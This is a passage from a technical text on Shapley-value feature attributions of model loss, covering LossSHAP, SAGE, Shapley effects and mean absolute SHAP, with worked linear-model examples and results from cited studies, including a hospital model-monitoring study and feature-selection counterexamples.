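With a label of 1, which lies inside the range, absolute error gives scores of −0.5, 0 and 0. It puts all the blame on $X_1$, the only feature the model handles correctly, whereas squared error put some on $X_3$. Because the scores depend on the loss function, reports of loss attributions should name the one used.

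For classifiers, the usual choice is the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. It has a neat interpretation under two assumptions: the model outputs the true probabilities, and we use conditional removal. $F(x_S)$ then gives the true probability of each class when we know only the features in $S$, and the value of a coalition is

$$v(S) = \ln p(y \mid x_S) = \ln \frac{p(y \mid x_S)}{p(y)} + \ln p(y).$$

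The last term is the same for every coalition, so it doesn't affect the scores. The term before it is the *pointwise mutual information* between the outcome and the known features. As Covert and colleagues explain, it measures how much less surprising the outcome is once we know those features. A feature's LossSHAP value is its contribution to this reduction in surprise, averaged over the orderings.

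The reduction in loss can be negative. In the previous section, a model gave a patient a 20% risk of readmission, compared with a baseline of 25.5%. If the patient stays out of hospital, the features share a total of $\ln(0.8/0.745) = 0.07$. If the patient comes back, they share $\ln(0.2/0.255) = -0.24$, because the features lowered the predicted probability of readmission. This can happen even if the model is right that one in five such patients comes back. A real model's probabilities are never exactly right, so in practice the scores mix the information in the features with the model's errors.

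Log loss also avoids the problem with logits that Pollard and Wray explained. A video frame that raises every answer's logit equally doesn't change the probabilities, so it gets no credit.

### Monitoring a hospital's model

We learn little about a feature from one labelled example, but a lasting change in its scores over thousands of examples is harder to attribute to chance. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used such changes to look for faults in a model that predicted how long patients would spend in the operating room, which a hospital could use to schedule surgery. The data covered 147,000 procedures at two hospitals over four years, with 2,185 features known before each operation.

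The researchers trained a tree-based model on the first year and ran it on the next three as if it were in use. They divided the squared error of the predictions among the features and plotted each feature's scores over time. Their sign convention is the reverse of LossSHAP's, so a positive score means the feature raised the loss. Their scores are also approximate, since they found no simple way to carry Shapley values exactly through a nonlinear function such as squared error, and they compute the loss before averaging over the removed features.

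They introduced one fault themselves by swapping the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 two-thirds of the way through the data, as a careless software change might do. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, averaged over the nearest 1,000 procedures. But the plot for room 6 showed that the feature switched at that point from lowering the loss to raising it.

The overall error did not reveal the fault because few procedures took place in those two rooms. If a fault raises the average squared error by half for 2% of procedures and leaves it unchanged for the rest, the overall error rises by only 1%. Ordinary fluctuations can easily hide a rise of that size. Checking the inputs might not have helped either, since swapping two rooms that are used equally often leaves the frequency of each room unchanged.

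The other two problems were already in the data, but nobody had noticed them. Shortly after the simulated deployment began, the feature for general anaesthesia started to raise the loss sharply. The researchers traced this to one of the hospitals, where a broken link between two electronic records had temporarily left the type of anaesthesia blank.

The third problem developed slowly. One feature recorded whether the patient was having an atrial fibrillation ablation, a procedure that treats an irregular heartbeat. This feature lowered the loss at first, but it gradually became less useful and was raising the loss by the end. The model had learned how long the procedure used to take, but it had become much shorter after the hospital introduced new catheters and specialised staff.

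The planted fault is the cleanest test because the researchers knew the right answer in advance, but they planted only one. The study doesn't measure how often the plots give false alarms, which matters when there are 2,185 of them to watch. For the ablation feature, a comparison of early and late procedures gave a p-value of $5.4 \times 10^{-19}$. The researchers tested a trend they had already seen, which normally makes a p-value too small. Here it makes little difference, because the value would still be about $10^{-15}$ after multiplying by the number of features. The more convincing evidence is that they went back to the hospital and found a concrete cause for both of the unplanned problems.

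Monitoring with LossSHAP also avoids some of the problems with single examples. A feature that the model uses correctly may have a negative score on a particular example, but monitoring compares the feature's current scores with its earlier ones. If they have changed, a person still has to look for the cause.

Lundberg and colleagues also used the loss scores to study how the model worked when nothing was wrong. Their plot of the scores for time of day showed that this feature lowered the loss most for operations starting just after 7:30 and 8:30 in the morning. The hospitals schedule long elective operations at those times, so the model was apparently using the time of day to identify them.

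All of this requires labels. The length of an operation is known the same day, but another model in the same paper predicts whether kidney patients will reach end-stage disease within four years. A fault in that model could go unnoticed for years before the labels arrived.

Some researchers therefore monitor the attributions of predictions, which don't require labels. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* did this for emergency department admissions during COVID-19. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) found that changes in these attributions can be more informative than changes in the inputs or the predictions. But the paper acknowledges that its method can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to the labels, or predict a loss of accuracy.

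The hospital's blank anaesthesia field changes the model's input, so the SHAP values could reveal that problem. The shorter ablations changed only the labels, so the model would make the same prediction for the same patient, with the same SHAP values as before. Only a comparison with the actual durations would show that the prediction was now too long.

### Actions and returns

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward. No label gives the correct action, so there is no loss of the kind used above. We can still separate what the agent does from how well it does. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three targets, each with its own value function. In all three, the players are the features of the current state.

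- *Behaviour*: the probability that the agent chooses a particular action when it knows only the features in the coalition.
- *Outcome*: the expected *return*, meaning the total of future rewards (usually with later ones counting for less), if the agent has to choose its action in this state from those features alone and acts normally in every other state.
- *Prediction*: the return that the agent or an observer predicts from those features.

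For behaviour and prediction, the value of a coalition is an average over the states that the agent visits and that match the known features, much like conditional removal. For the outcome, the missing information can lead the agent to act differently, and the value includes the consequences.

A delivery robot reaches a junction. It earns 10 on the left road if that road is open and 0 if it is blocked, and it always earns 6 on the right road. Rain lowers its earnings by 2 on either road. The delivery then ends. The robot goes left if the left road is open and right otherwise, and it predicts its earnings correctly. The four combinations of road and weather are equally common. Today the left road is blocked and it is raining.

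| Target | Knowing nothing | Knowing both features | Score for the blocked road | Score for rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of going right | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Expected return | 1 | 4 | +3 | 0 |
| Predicted return | 7 | 4 | −2 | −1 |

A robot that knows nothing about the state goes left half the time and right half the time. On this rainy day, going left earns −2 and going right earns 4, so it earns 1 on average. A robot that knows the road is blocked always goes right, so this feature adds 3 to the expected return. The same feature lowers the predicted return by 2, because the robot should expect to earn less when the road is blocked. Rain scores 0 for the first two targets, because knowing about it never changes which way the robot goes. It scores −1 for the third, the predicted return, because it changes what the robot should expect to earn.

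The outcome scores are the closest of the three to LossSHAP, since they measure how knowing a feature affects performance. Unlike a loss, though, the return depends on how the world responds to the agent's action, so calculating these scores requires finding out what would have happened after actions the agent didn't take. The prediction scores, like SHAP values, can't show whether the prediction is right. If the robot overestimated what it could earn in the rain, its predicted return would change, but the scores for its behaviour and its outcome would stay the same.

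## What do the Shapley values of a model's loss over a dataset measure?

A LossSHAP score depends partly on the luck of a single label. SAGE, short for "Shapley additive global importance", reduces the luck by dividing the average loss over many labelled examples. The value of a coalition is the fall in average loss when the model moves from the baseline prediction to the prediction that uses the coalition's features:

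$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F(x_\varnothing), Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F(X_S), Y)\big]$$

SAGE uses conditional removal. The empty coalition has value 0, so the scores add up to the total reduction in loss from using the model's predictions instead of its average prediction. The model stays fixed, unlike in related measures that fit a new model for each coalition.

Before SAGE, Casalicchio and colleagues applied the Shapley value to feature importance across a dataset in a 2019 method called SFIMP. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for feature importance, lists both methods.

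### SAGE is the average of LossSHAP

For one labelled example $(x, y)$, let $v_{x,y}(S) = \ell(F(x_\varnothing), y) - \ell(F(x_S), y)$. This is the LossSHAP game plus a constant, so its Shapley values are the LossSHAP values. Averaging over examples gives $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[v_{X,Y}(S)]$ for every coalition. Now write $c_S$ for the Shapley weight of coalition $S$ and put this average into the formula:

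$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S} c_S\, \mathbb{E}\big[v_{X,Y}(S \cup \{i\}) - v_{X,Y}(S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{S} c_S \big(v_{X,Y}(S \cup \{i\}) - v_{X,Y}(S)\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_i(v_{X,Y})\big]$$

The weights depend only on the size of $S$, so they are the same for every example and the average can move outside the sum. For a finite dataset, this is additivity applied once for each example.

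*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that, for a total loss, a feature's score on two pooled datasets is the sum of its scores on each. For an average loss, the pooled score is the average of the two scores, weighted by the number of examples in each dataset, as long as both use the same baseline and removal rule.

### The linear model again

In the previous section, the LossSHAP value of feature $i$ in an additive model with independent features came out as $a_i\,(2y - b - f(x))$, where $a_i$ is its SHAP value and $b$ the baseline. SAGE is the average of this expression. In the linear model with two known faults, $a_i = w_i x_i$ and $b = 0$. If $\beta_j$ is the true coefficient of feature $j$ and $w_j$ the fitted one, then

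$$2Y - f(X) = \sum_j (2\beta_j - w_j)\,X_j + 2\varepsilon.$$

We multiply this by $w_i X_i$ and average. The features are independent with mean 0, so the products of different features average to zero, and so does the product with the noise. Only the term with $j = i$ is left:

$$\phi_i = (2\beta_i w_i - w_i^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(X_i)$$

| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
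| True coefficient | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Fitted coefficient | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| SAGE, fitted model | 4 | 0.75 | −1 | 3.75 |
| SAGE, true function | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |

The total of 3.75 matches the fall in mean squared error from the first section, from 6 to 2.25.

$X_3$ scores −1 because it is unrelated to $Y$, so using it only adds variance to the predictions. The added variance is 1, which raises the mean squared error by 1 whichever other features are present. Deleting the $X_3$ term from the model would lower the error from 2.25 to 1.25.

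This is much less clear from single examples. $X_3$ gets a positive LossSHAP value on about 40% of examples, and $X_1$, which the model handles perfectly, gets a negative one on about 30%.

The last row of the table shows each feature's share of the loss that a perfect model would have avoided. Each entry equals $(\beta_i - w_i)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_i)$, so it is zero exactly when the model gives the feature the correct weight. In practice nobody has the true function's scores, and the fitted model's scores alone don't reveal every fault. For example, $X_2$ has a positive score even though the model gives it half the weight it should.

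A positive score doesn't show whether the model relies on $X_2$ too little or too much. If the true coefficient of $X_2$ stays at 1 and the fitted coefficient is $w$, the score is $2w - w^2$. It rises from 0 at $w = 0$ to a maximum of 1 at $w = 1$, falls back to 0 at $w = 2$, and is negative beyond that. Both $w = 0.5$ and $w = 1.5$ therefore give a score of 0.75. A score of 0 could mean that the model doesn't use $X_2$ or that its coefficient for $X_2$ is twice what it should be.

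An average can also hide opposite effects in different groups. Suppose a model gives a feature a coefficient of 1, and the true coefficient is 1 at one hospital and 0 at another. The feature scores $+1$ at the first and $-1$ at the second, so if the hospitals have the same number of patients, its overall SAGE score is 0. Scoring the hospitals separately would show that using the feature increases the model's loss at the second.

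Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, object that the size of a Shapley importance score has no plain meaning, and ask how anyone should interpret a value of 7.2. For this linear model, the score is the amount by which a feature changes the loss, which is the same in every coalition. When features interact or overlap, the score averages different amounts, and no single removal reproduces it. The objection is right in that case, though the scores still sum to the fall in loss. Reading the scores as percentages of that total can also be awkward, since $X_1$ accounts for 107% of it here.

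### Average information about the label

SAGE has a cleaner interpretation when the model is a classifier that outputs the true probability of each class and the loss is the log loss. In that case, as with LossSHAP, $F(x_S)$ is the true probability of each class given only the features in $S$, and the average loss of the coalition is $\mathbb{E}[-\ln p(Y \mid X_S)]$. This is the *conditional entropy* $H(Y \mid X_S)$, a measure of how uncertain the label remains when we know the features in $S$. The value of the coalition is therefore

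$$v(S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_S) = I(Y; X_S),$$

the *mutual information* between the label and those features. A feature's SAGE value is a weighted average of the further information it provides in each coalition:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} c_S\, I(Y; X_i \mid X_S)$$

None of these terms can be negative. The restricted model is the best possible predictor from the features it has, and an extra feature can't make the best predictor worse on average, because predictors that don't use that feature are still available.

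The readmission example from the last section shows how the negative values disappear. The features' Shapley values summed to $+0.07$ if the patient stayed out of hospital and $-0.24$ if the patient came back. If the true risk is the predicted 20%, the average over the two outcomes is $0.8 \times 0.071 - 0.2 \times 0.243$, or about 0.008.

Covert and colleagues show a similar result for squared error. If the model predicts the true average of $Y$ for every input, the value of a coalition is the variance of $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]$, which can't fall when a feature joins. They add that the scores then describe relationships in the data as well as the model. The scores don't depend on how a feature is encoded. A biologist who records the logarithm of a gene's activity instead of the activity, and adjusts the model accordingly, gets the same SAGE values.

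So a reliably negative SAGE score, unlike a negative LossSHAP value, shows that a model isn't optimal, but only with conditional removal. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* notes that in practice people compute SAGE with marginal removal, as Covert and colleagues did in their experiments.

For example, suppose $Y = X_1 + 0.5X_2$ plus noise, both features have variance 1, their correlation is −0.9, and the model has learned this relationship exactly. The two features mostly cancel, so the baseline prediction's error (leaving out the noise) is only 0.35. With marginal removal and only $X_2$ available, the output is $0.5X_2$ and the error is the variance of $X_1$, which is 1. $X_2$ therefore raises the error by 0.65 if it joins first. It lowers the error by 0.25 if it joins second, so its score, averaged over the two orders, is −0.2. With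 conditional removal its score is $+0.10$. An analyst who used marginal removal could mistake the negative score for a sign of a fault in the model, which has none.

### Training data or new data?

The scores depend on which examples we average the loss over, and they can differ a lot between the training examples and new ones. Suppose we fitted our linear model by least squares to a small sample in which the three features happened to be uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Least squares picks the coefficients that best fit that sample, so when we compute the scores on the training data, the fitted coefficients 2, 0.5 and 1 take the place of the true coefficients. With $\beta_i = w_i$, the formula gives each feature a score of $w_i^2$.

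| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAGE on the training data | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 5.25 |
| SAGE on new data | 4 | 0.75 | −1 | 3.75 |

On the training data, $X_3$ looks useful and outranks $X_2$ because the model fitted a chance correlation between $X_3$ and $Y$ in that data. The correlation is absent from new data, so $X_3$ is worth less there. $X_2$ is worth more on new data than on the training data, because the training sample happened to understate its effect and so its coefficient is too small. Errors this large would be likely only with a handful of training examples, but smaller errors have the same kind of effect.

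Scores calculated on the training data show which features the model used to fit that data, and a feature whose score drops sharply on new data is a likely source of overfitting. But to measure which features help the model predict, you need examples it hasn't seen. Covert and colleagues calculated their scores on test data held out from training and tuning.

There must also be enough of these examples. In our model, the LossSHAP value of $X_3$ has a standard deviation of 3.5 across examples. With 100 new examples, its average has a standard error of 0.35, so a true score of −1 would usually be distinguishable from zero. With 10 examples, the standard error is 1.1, and the estimate could easily be positive.

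### The 2020 experiments

Covert and colleagues tested SAGE on five datasets: a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, demand for rental bikes, German credit records, breast cancer subtypes and the MNIST digits. They compared it with other methods that score features over a whole dataset. A *permutation test* shuffles one feature's column and measures how much the loss rises. *Feature ablation* retrains the model without one feature, and *univariate* scores come from models that use one feature each.

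In their main test, they checked whether the summed scores of a group of features give a good estimate of how well a model can perform using only those features. They drew 5,000 random subsets of the features (1,500 for MNIST), trained a new model on each, and measured the correlation between the models' performance and the subsets' summed scores.

| | SAGE | Permutation test | Univariate | Feature ablation |
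| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank | 0.9937 | 0.9918 | 0.9666 | 0.9779 |
| Bikes | 0.9815 | 0.9798 | 0.9587 | 0.9651 |
| Credit | 0.9565 | 0.9571 | 0.9542 | 0.2621 |
| Breast cancer | 0.8611 | 0.8581 | 0.8718 | −0.0371 |
| MNIST | 0.4868 | 0.4855 | 0.4865 | −0.4536 |

SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets, but its lead over the next method was at most 0.002. Permutation tests did slightly better than SAGE on the credit data, and univariate scores did better on the breast cancer data, with a correlation of 0.8718 to SAGE's 0.8611. Only feature ablation did badly, much as leave-one-out did on MNIST in the 80-method comparison.

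The test may be too easy to separate the better methods. Covert and colleagues drew subset sizes uniformly from the whole range, so some subsets were nearly empty and others nearly complete. Larger subsets usually give better models, and their summed scores are also larger if most scores are positive, so even giving every feature the same positive score would produce some correlation. On this evidence, someone with 16 features and a working permutation test would gain little by switching to SAGE.

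In a second, more demanding test, the researchers retrained digit classifiers on only the highest-ranked pixels, and then on only the lowest-ranked. SAGE was best at finding pixels that give an accurate classifier. Univariate scores were best at finding pixels that give a poor one, which most of the other methods failed to do.

The breast cancer model used 50 genes, a few with known links to the disease and the rest chosen at random. The genes with known links got the highest scores, led by *BCL11A*, which is known to be linked to an aggressive form of the disease. This is reassuring, but it only checks whether the scores are plausible, and it uses only 111 test patients.

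Covert and colleagues used the bank data to test whether the scores could reveal errors in the data. They corrupted one column at a time in the test data. In one version, they raised the month by one, so a call in May appeared as a call in June. In two others, they converted call duration from minutes to seconds or to hours. The model's accuracy fell each time. The score for month was much lower than on clean data, and the scores for duration also revealed the change.

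If someone records $X_1$ in our linear model in a unit ten times smaller, its values become ten times larger, which has the same effect as changing its coefficient from 2 to 20. Its score drops from 4 to $2 \times 2 \times 20 - 20^2 = -320$, and the scores of $X_2$ and $X_3$ stay the same, so it is clear which column is wrong.

This is weaker evidence for monitoring than the hospital study in the previous section. The bank model's overall accuracy had already revealed a problem, so SAGE was needed only to locate it. Checking the column's average would have caught a duration sixty times too long without any labels. The shifted month is a more useful example because every value in the column still looks like an ordinary month.

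### Do the scores match the truth?

The correct scores are unknown for real data, so Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, generated artificial data for which they could calculate them. They took the correct scores to be those the features would get with an optimal model and unlimited data. They fitted six kinds of model to 200 or 1,000 examples with ten features, and estimated SAGE with conditional removal on a separate sample. Two of the models were *tabular foundation models*, pretrained networks that predict from labelled examples supplied as part of the input. Three used boosted decision trees, and the last was an elastic net, a form of linear regression.

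When the true relationship was nonlinear, the rank correlation between estimated and correct scores averaged between 0.79 and 0.82 for the foundation models and the trees. The elastic net was far worse at finding which features mattered at all. When the outcome depended only on products of features, just 36% of its top-ranked features belonged there, compared with 92% to 96% for both foundation models and two of the tree models. A linear model can't represent a product, so it gets no predictive power from the features involved. SAGE's scores are correct for that model, but they don't show that the features are unimportant in the world.

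*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) proves a version of this point. It shows that the gap between a fitted model's SAGE values and the ideal ones comes from the model's *excess risk* (the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest possible loss), apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the data grow. In our linear model, the gaps are the 0, 0.25 and 1 in the last row of the first table. With more test data we could estimate the score of −1 for $X_3$ more precisely, but only a better model would bring it to 0.

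Yasenov and Adams-Cohen estimated SAGE from only 128 examples per run and with at most ten features, so their results don't show how well it works with hundreds of features.

### High scores don't always make a good subset

Many people rank features by Shapley score and keep the top few, to save money on measurements or simplify the model, but the scores weren't designed for selecting features. Methods built for selection return one best coalition of features instead of dividing credit among them, and Covert and colleagues found that the efficiency and additivity axioms have no counterpart for these methods.

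Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) argue in *Shapley values for feature selection* that the axioms can work against selection, using small abstract games as examples. In one game, three players have Shapley values of 2, 4 and 4, but the two highest-scoring players together reach a value of only 7, when 10 is possible.

A bathroom scale can produce these numbers. Suppose people's true weights have a variance of 10, and the scale adds an independent error with a variance of $30/7$. Two features are the scale's reading, shown on two identical displays, and the third is the error, known from a calibration check, for example. The model predicts the true weight as well as possible from the features in a coalition, and the coalition's value is the fall in mean squared error.

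| Features available | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Error only | 0 |
| One display, or both | 7 |
| Error and at least one display | 10 |

The error alone gives no information about anyone's weight, but subtracting it from the reading gives the weight exactly. A display adds 7 if it comes first, 10 if only the error comes before it, and nothing if the other display is already there. Each display's score is therefore $7/3 + 10/6 = 4$, and the error gets the remaining 2. Keeping the two features with the highest scores means keeping both displays, for a value of 7, while the error and either display would give 10.

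The symmetry axiom is part of the cause. It requires identical features to have identical scores, so if one copy ranks near the top, the other ranks right beside it, even though the second adds nothing once we have the first. Leave-one-out also selects features poorly here. It gives both displays a score of 0 and the error a score of 3, so its first choice would be the error, which is useless alone.

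*Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) gives an example with no identical columns for an analyst to spot in advance. The target is $T = A + B + C$ plus noise, and a fourth feature is $S = A + B + C$ plus separate noise. $A$, $B$, $C$ and both noise terms each have a variance of 4. $S$ adds no information about $T$ once we know $A$, $B$ and $C$. Yet when the value of a coalition is the share of variance that a regression explains, $S$ gets a Shapley value of 0.255, while $A$, $B$ and $C$ get 0.165 each. The SAGE values of the optimal model are these numbers times the variance of $T$, so they rank the features in the same order.

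Ma and Tourani's figures also show how much the ranking costs at each size:

| Features kept | Top of the ranking | Variance explained | Best choice | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $S$ | 56% | $S$ | 56% |
| 2 | $S$, $A$ | 58% | $S$, $A$ | 58% |
| 3 | $S$, $A$, $B$ | 63% | $A$, $B$, $C$ | 75% |

The ranking gives the best choice when we can measure only one or two features, because $S$ is a good summary of three quantities that we can't all measure separately. The ranking fails when we can measure all three.

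### Is credit for a redundant feature a mistake?

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, argue that SAGE leads to false discoveries by giving positive scores to redundant features. In their example, the outcome depends on only one feature, but SAGE also gives a positive score to a second feature whose correlation with the first is 0.6. With an optimal model and conditional removal, the second feature would get 18% of the total. They propose that a feature should score zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide.

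Yasenov and Adams-Cohen reply, in effect, that giving a stand-in feature some of the credit isn't a mistake, because it does help when the original is missing. The two papers are meant for different users. A biologist looking for genes that matter in their own right needs the stricter rule, while a clinic that can't afford the better test may care about the stand-in.

For the stricter purpose, *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) takes the minimum of a feature's marginal contributions instead of their average. In the paper's example, $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and only $X_3$ influences the outcome directly. The Shapley values are $2/6$, $5/6$ and $11/6$, so all three features look important. The minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1, which correctly leave only $X_3$. The minimum is also correct for Ma and Tourani's example, because $S$ adds nothing once the other three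 are included, while each of those always adds something.

The method assumes that a feature that adds nothing to one coalition adds nothing to any larger one. This assumption fails for the bathroom scale, because the error is useless alone but valuable alongside a reading. Using the minimum would exclude the error and both displays. Zheng and Raskutti derive the assumption partly from the condition that the outcome doesn't influence any of the features. A scale's reading violates this condition, as do many medical features, such as symptoms when the outcome is a disease.

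### Why use SAGE for selection anyway?

Ma and Tourani prove a result that limits this problem. If one feature alone makes another redundant, but not the other way round, the first always gets the higher score, provided that the independences in the data reflect the causal structure and not coincidence. $S$ could outrank $A$ only because making $S$ redundant takes $A$, $B$ and $C$ together.

The experiments are also fairly favourable. SAGE picked the best pixels on MNIST, and Shapley values of the average loss did best overall at choosing genes in the 80-method comparison. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen included correlated stand-ins among their ten features. For nonlinear relationships, about 98% of the features that SAGE ranked highest with the foundation models were still ones the outcome really depended on. However, they gave the procedure the number of such features, which an analyst wouldn't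 know. In the simulations by Fryer and colleagues, SAGE ranked the features well in two cases out of three.

Ranking features also takes much less computation than searching every subset, since 50 features have more than a quadrillion subsets. An analyst can use SAGE to draw up a shortlist, then retrain the model without each shortlisted feature in turn. In the scale example, dropping one display would leave the error unchanged, and the calibration record could take its place on the list.

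## Can averaged prediction attributions stand in for loss-level importance?

SAGE needs a label for every example. Many analysts instead calculate SHAP values for every input in a dataset and rank the features by *mean absolute SHAP value*, the average size of a feature's scores with the signs ignored:

$$I_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\phi_i(X)|\,\big]$$

This is common in medicine. *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning for thyroid nodule malignancy risk* ranks predictors of thyroid cancer this way, and *An explainable AI-driven hybrid feature selection approach for coronary artery disease diagnosis* uses such rankings to choose features for a heart disease model.

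### Why ignore the signs?

The signed scores average to zero. Here are the SHAP values for all four kinds of patient in the hospital example, which are equally common:

| Patient | Prediction | Age | Surgery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 or under, no surgery | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| 70 or under, surgery | 4 | −3 | 2 |
| Over 70, no surgery | 2 | 1 | −4 |
| Over 70, surgery | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 0 | 0 |
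| Average absolute value | | 2 | 3 |

This happens for any model if we average over the same data that supplied the baseline. With conditional removal, $F(X_S)$ has the same average for every coalition, so adding a feature never changes it. With marginal removal, the average can differ between coalitions, but it is the same for a coalition and its complement. A feature therefore changes the average by opposite amounts when it joins a coalition $S$ and when it joins the coalition of all other features outside $S$. These two coalitions have equal Shapley weights, so the contributions cancel.

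The average signed SHAP value is zero for every feature unless the scored data differ from the reference data, in which case it reflects the difference between them. The heart disease paper says instead that it reflects a feature's global influence on the predictions.

Absolute values prevent the cancellation, but they also break efficiency. The mean absolute SHAP values for age and surgery add up to 5 days, while the predictions differ from the baseline by only 3.5 days on average. (The baseline is also 5 days, by coincidence.) The total can't be smaller than the average difference, and it can be far larger if the features' SHAP values often have opposite signs. For example, suppose the model is $10X_1 - 10X_2$, and both features have a standard normal distribution with a correlation of 0.99. With marginal removal, each feature has a mean absolute SHAP value of about 8, for a total of 16,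 but the predictions differ from the baseline by only 1.1 on average. A chart that converts these values to percentages therefore shows shares of a total that has no meaning of its own.

For the linear model with two known faults, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is $w_i x_i$. A standard normal variable has a mean absolute value of $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, so the mean absolute SHAP values for the coefficients 2, 0.5 and 1 are 1.60, 0.40 and 0.80.

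### Shapley effects

Shapley effects also summarise a model's outputs over a dataset without labels, but their total does have a meaning. The value of a coalition is the variance of the output when only its features are available:

$$w(S) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]\big)$$

The empty coalition has value 0 because its output is constant, and the full set has value $\mathrm{Var}(f(X))$, so the scores split the variance of the model's output among the features. No score can be negative, since knowing an extra feature never lowers the variance of the conditional average.

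In the linear model, the output with only the features in $S$ is $\sum_{j \in S} w_j X_j$, which has variance $\sum_{j \in S} w_j^2$. Adding feature $i$ to any coalition increases this variance by $w_i^2$, so the Shapley effects are 4, 0.25 and 1.

| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2.8 |
| Shapley effects | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 5.25 |
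| SAGE | 4 | 0.75 | −1 | 3.75 |

Both label-free measures rank $X_3$ second, although it has no bearing on $Y$. SAGE ranks it last, with a negative score. Suppose an analyst can keep only two features and fits a new linear model to them. Using the label-free rankings, the analyst would keep $X_1$ and $X_3$, and the best such model has a mean squared error of 2. Using SAGE, the analyst would keep $X_1$ and $X_2$, which lowers the error to 1.

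In the hospital example, the variance of the predictions is 17. Age alone accounts for 4 and surgery alone for 9, and the remaining 4 comes from their interaction. The Shapley effects split the interaction equally, so age gets 6 and surgery gets 11.

Mean absolute SHAP and Shapley effects can also disagree. Suppose a past organ transplant adds 10 days to the predicted stay, but only 1% of patients have had one. Another feature, unrelated to transplants, raises the prediction by half a day for half the patients and lowers it by half a day for the rest. The transplant has a smaller mean absolute SHAP value than the other feature (0.20 versus 0.50) but a larger Shapley effect (0.99 versus 0.25), because squaring gives more weight to rare, large effects. So even for a perfect model, mean absolute SHAP can rank features differently from SAGE with squared error.

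Papers don't always use the names of these measures consistently. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) uses the name SAGE for a value function that compares the restricted output with $f(X)$ instead of the label. Its scores are Shapley effects, and in our example $X_3$ would get $+1$ from this version and $-1$ from the original SAGE. Conversely, Sarpong and Commey head their entry on SAGE "Global Shapley Effects", although the value function they give uses labels.

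### From one prediction to the whole dataset

In *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) show how value functions for single predictions lead to Shapley effects. They start from Baseline Shapley, which compares two inputs, and average over the comparison input to get SHAP with marginal removal. The conditional version, measured from the baseline, has the value function $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. Squaring this gives

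$$w_x(S) = \big(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]\big)^2,$$

and the average of $w_x(S)$ over all inputs is $w(S)$, the variance that Shapley effects divide. By additivity, a feature's Shapley effect is therefore the average of its Shapley values for the squared games, a result that Borgonovo and colleagues credit to Mase and colleagues.

At the input $(1, -1, 1)$, the squared game of our linear model gives scores of 5, −1.25 and 2.5, which add up to $2.5^2 = 6.25$. These equal the LossSHAP values we found for a label of 2.5, because the squared game uses the model's prediction as the label. Over all inputs, the scores average 4, 0.25 and 1.

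Mean absolute SHAP doesn't have this property because an absolute value, unlike an average, can't be moved through the Shapley formula.

Borgonovo and colleagues warn that averaging absolute scores may be ad hoc, since one could equally take the largest score or the 95th percentile. In the transplant example, this choice changes which feature ranks higher. The largest absolute score is 9.9 days for the transplant and 0.5 for the other feature, but the 95th percentiles are 0.1 and 0.5. Borgonovo and colleagues recommend comparing any such summary with a measure defined for the whole dataset.

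They applied these measures to a neural network that predicts health insurance premiums from ten features, using records of 986 people. Age lowered the predicted premium for people under 30 and raised it for people over 50, compared with an average policyholder. A signed average hides this kind of pattern. Age had the largest Shapley effect overall, but organ transplants had the largest among people aged 30 to 40. A single ranking for the whole dataset would not have shown this difference, whether or not it used labels.

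The network's $R^2$ was 0.93 on the training data and 0.80 on the test data, so it probably overfitted somewhat. Shapley effects can't show which features were responsible.

### When do Shapley effects and SAGE agree?

For squared error and conditional removal, a short calculation shows exactly how the two measures differ. When we expand the squares in SAGE's value function, we get

$$v(S) = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(Y, F(X_S)\big) - \mathrm{Var}\big(F(X_S)\big).$$

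Now write $Y$ as the prediction $f(X)$ plus the error $Y - f(X)$. Since $F(X_S)$ is the conditional average of $f(X)$, its covariance with $f(X)$ equals its own variance. Therefore

$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}\big(F(X_S)\big) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(Y - f(X),\, F(X_S)\big).$$

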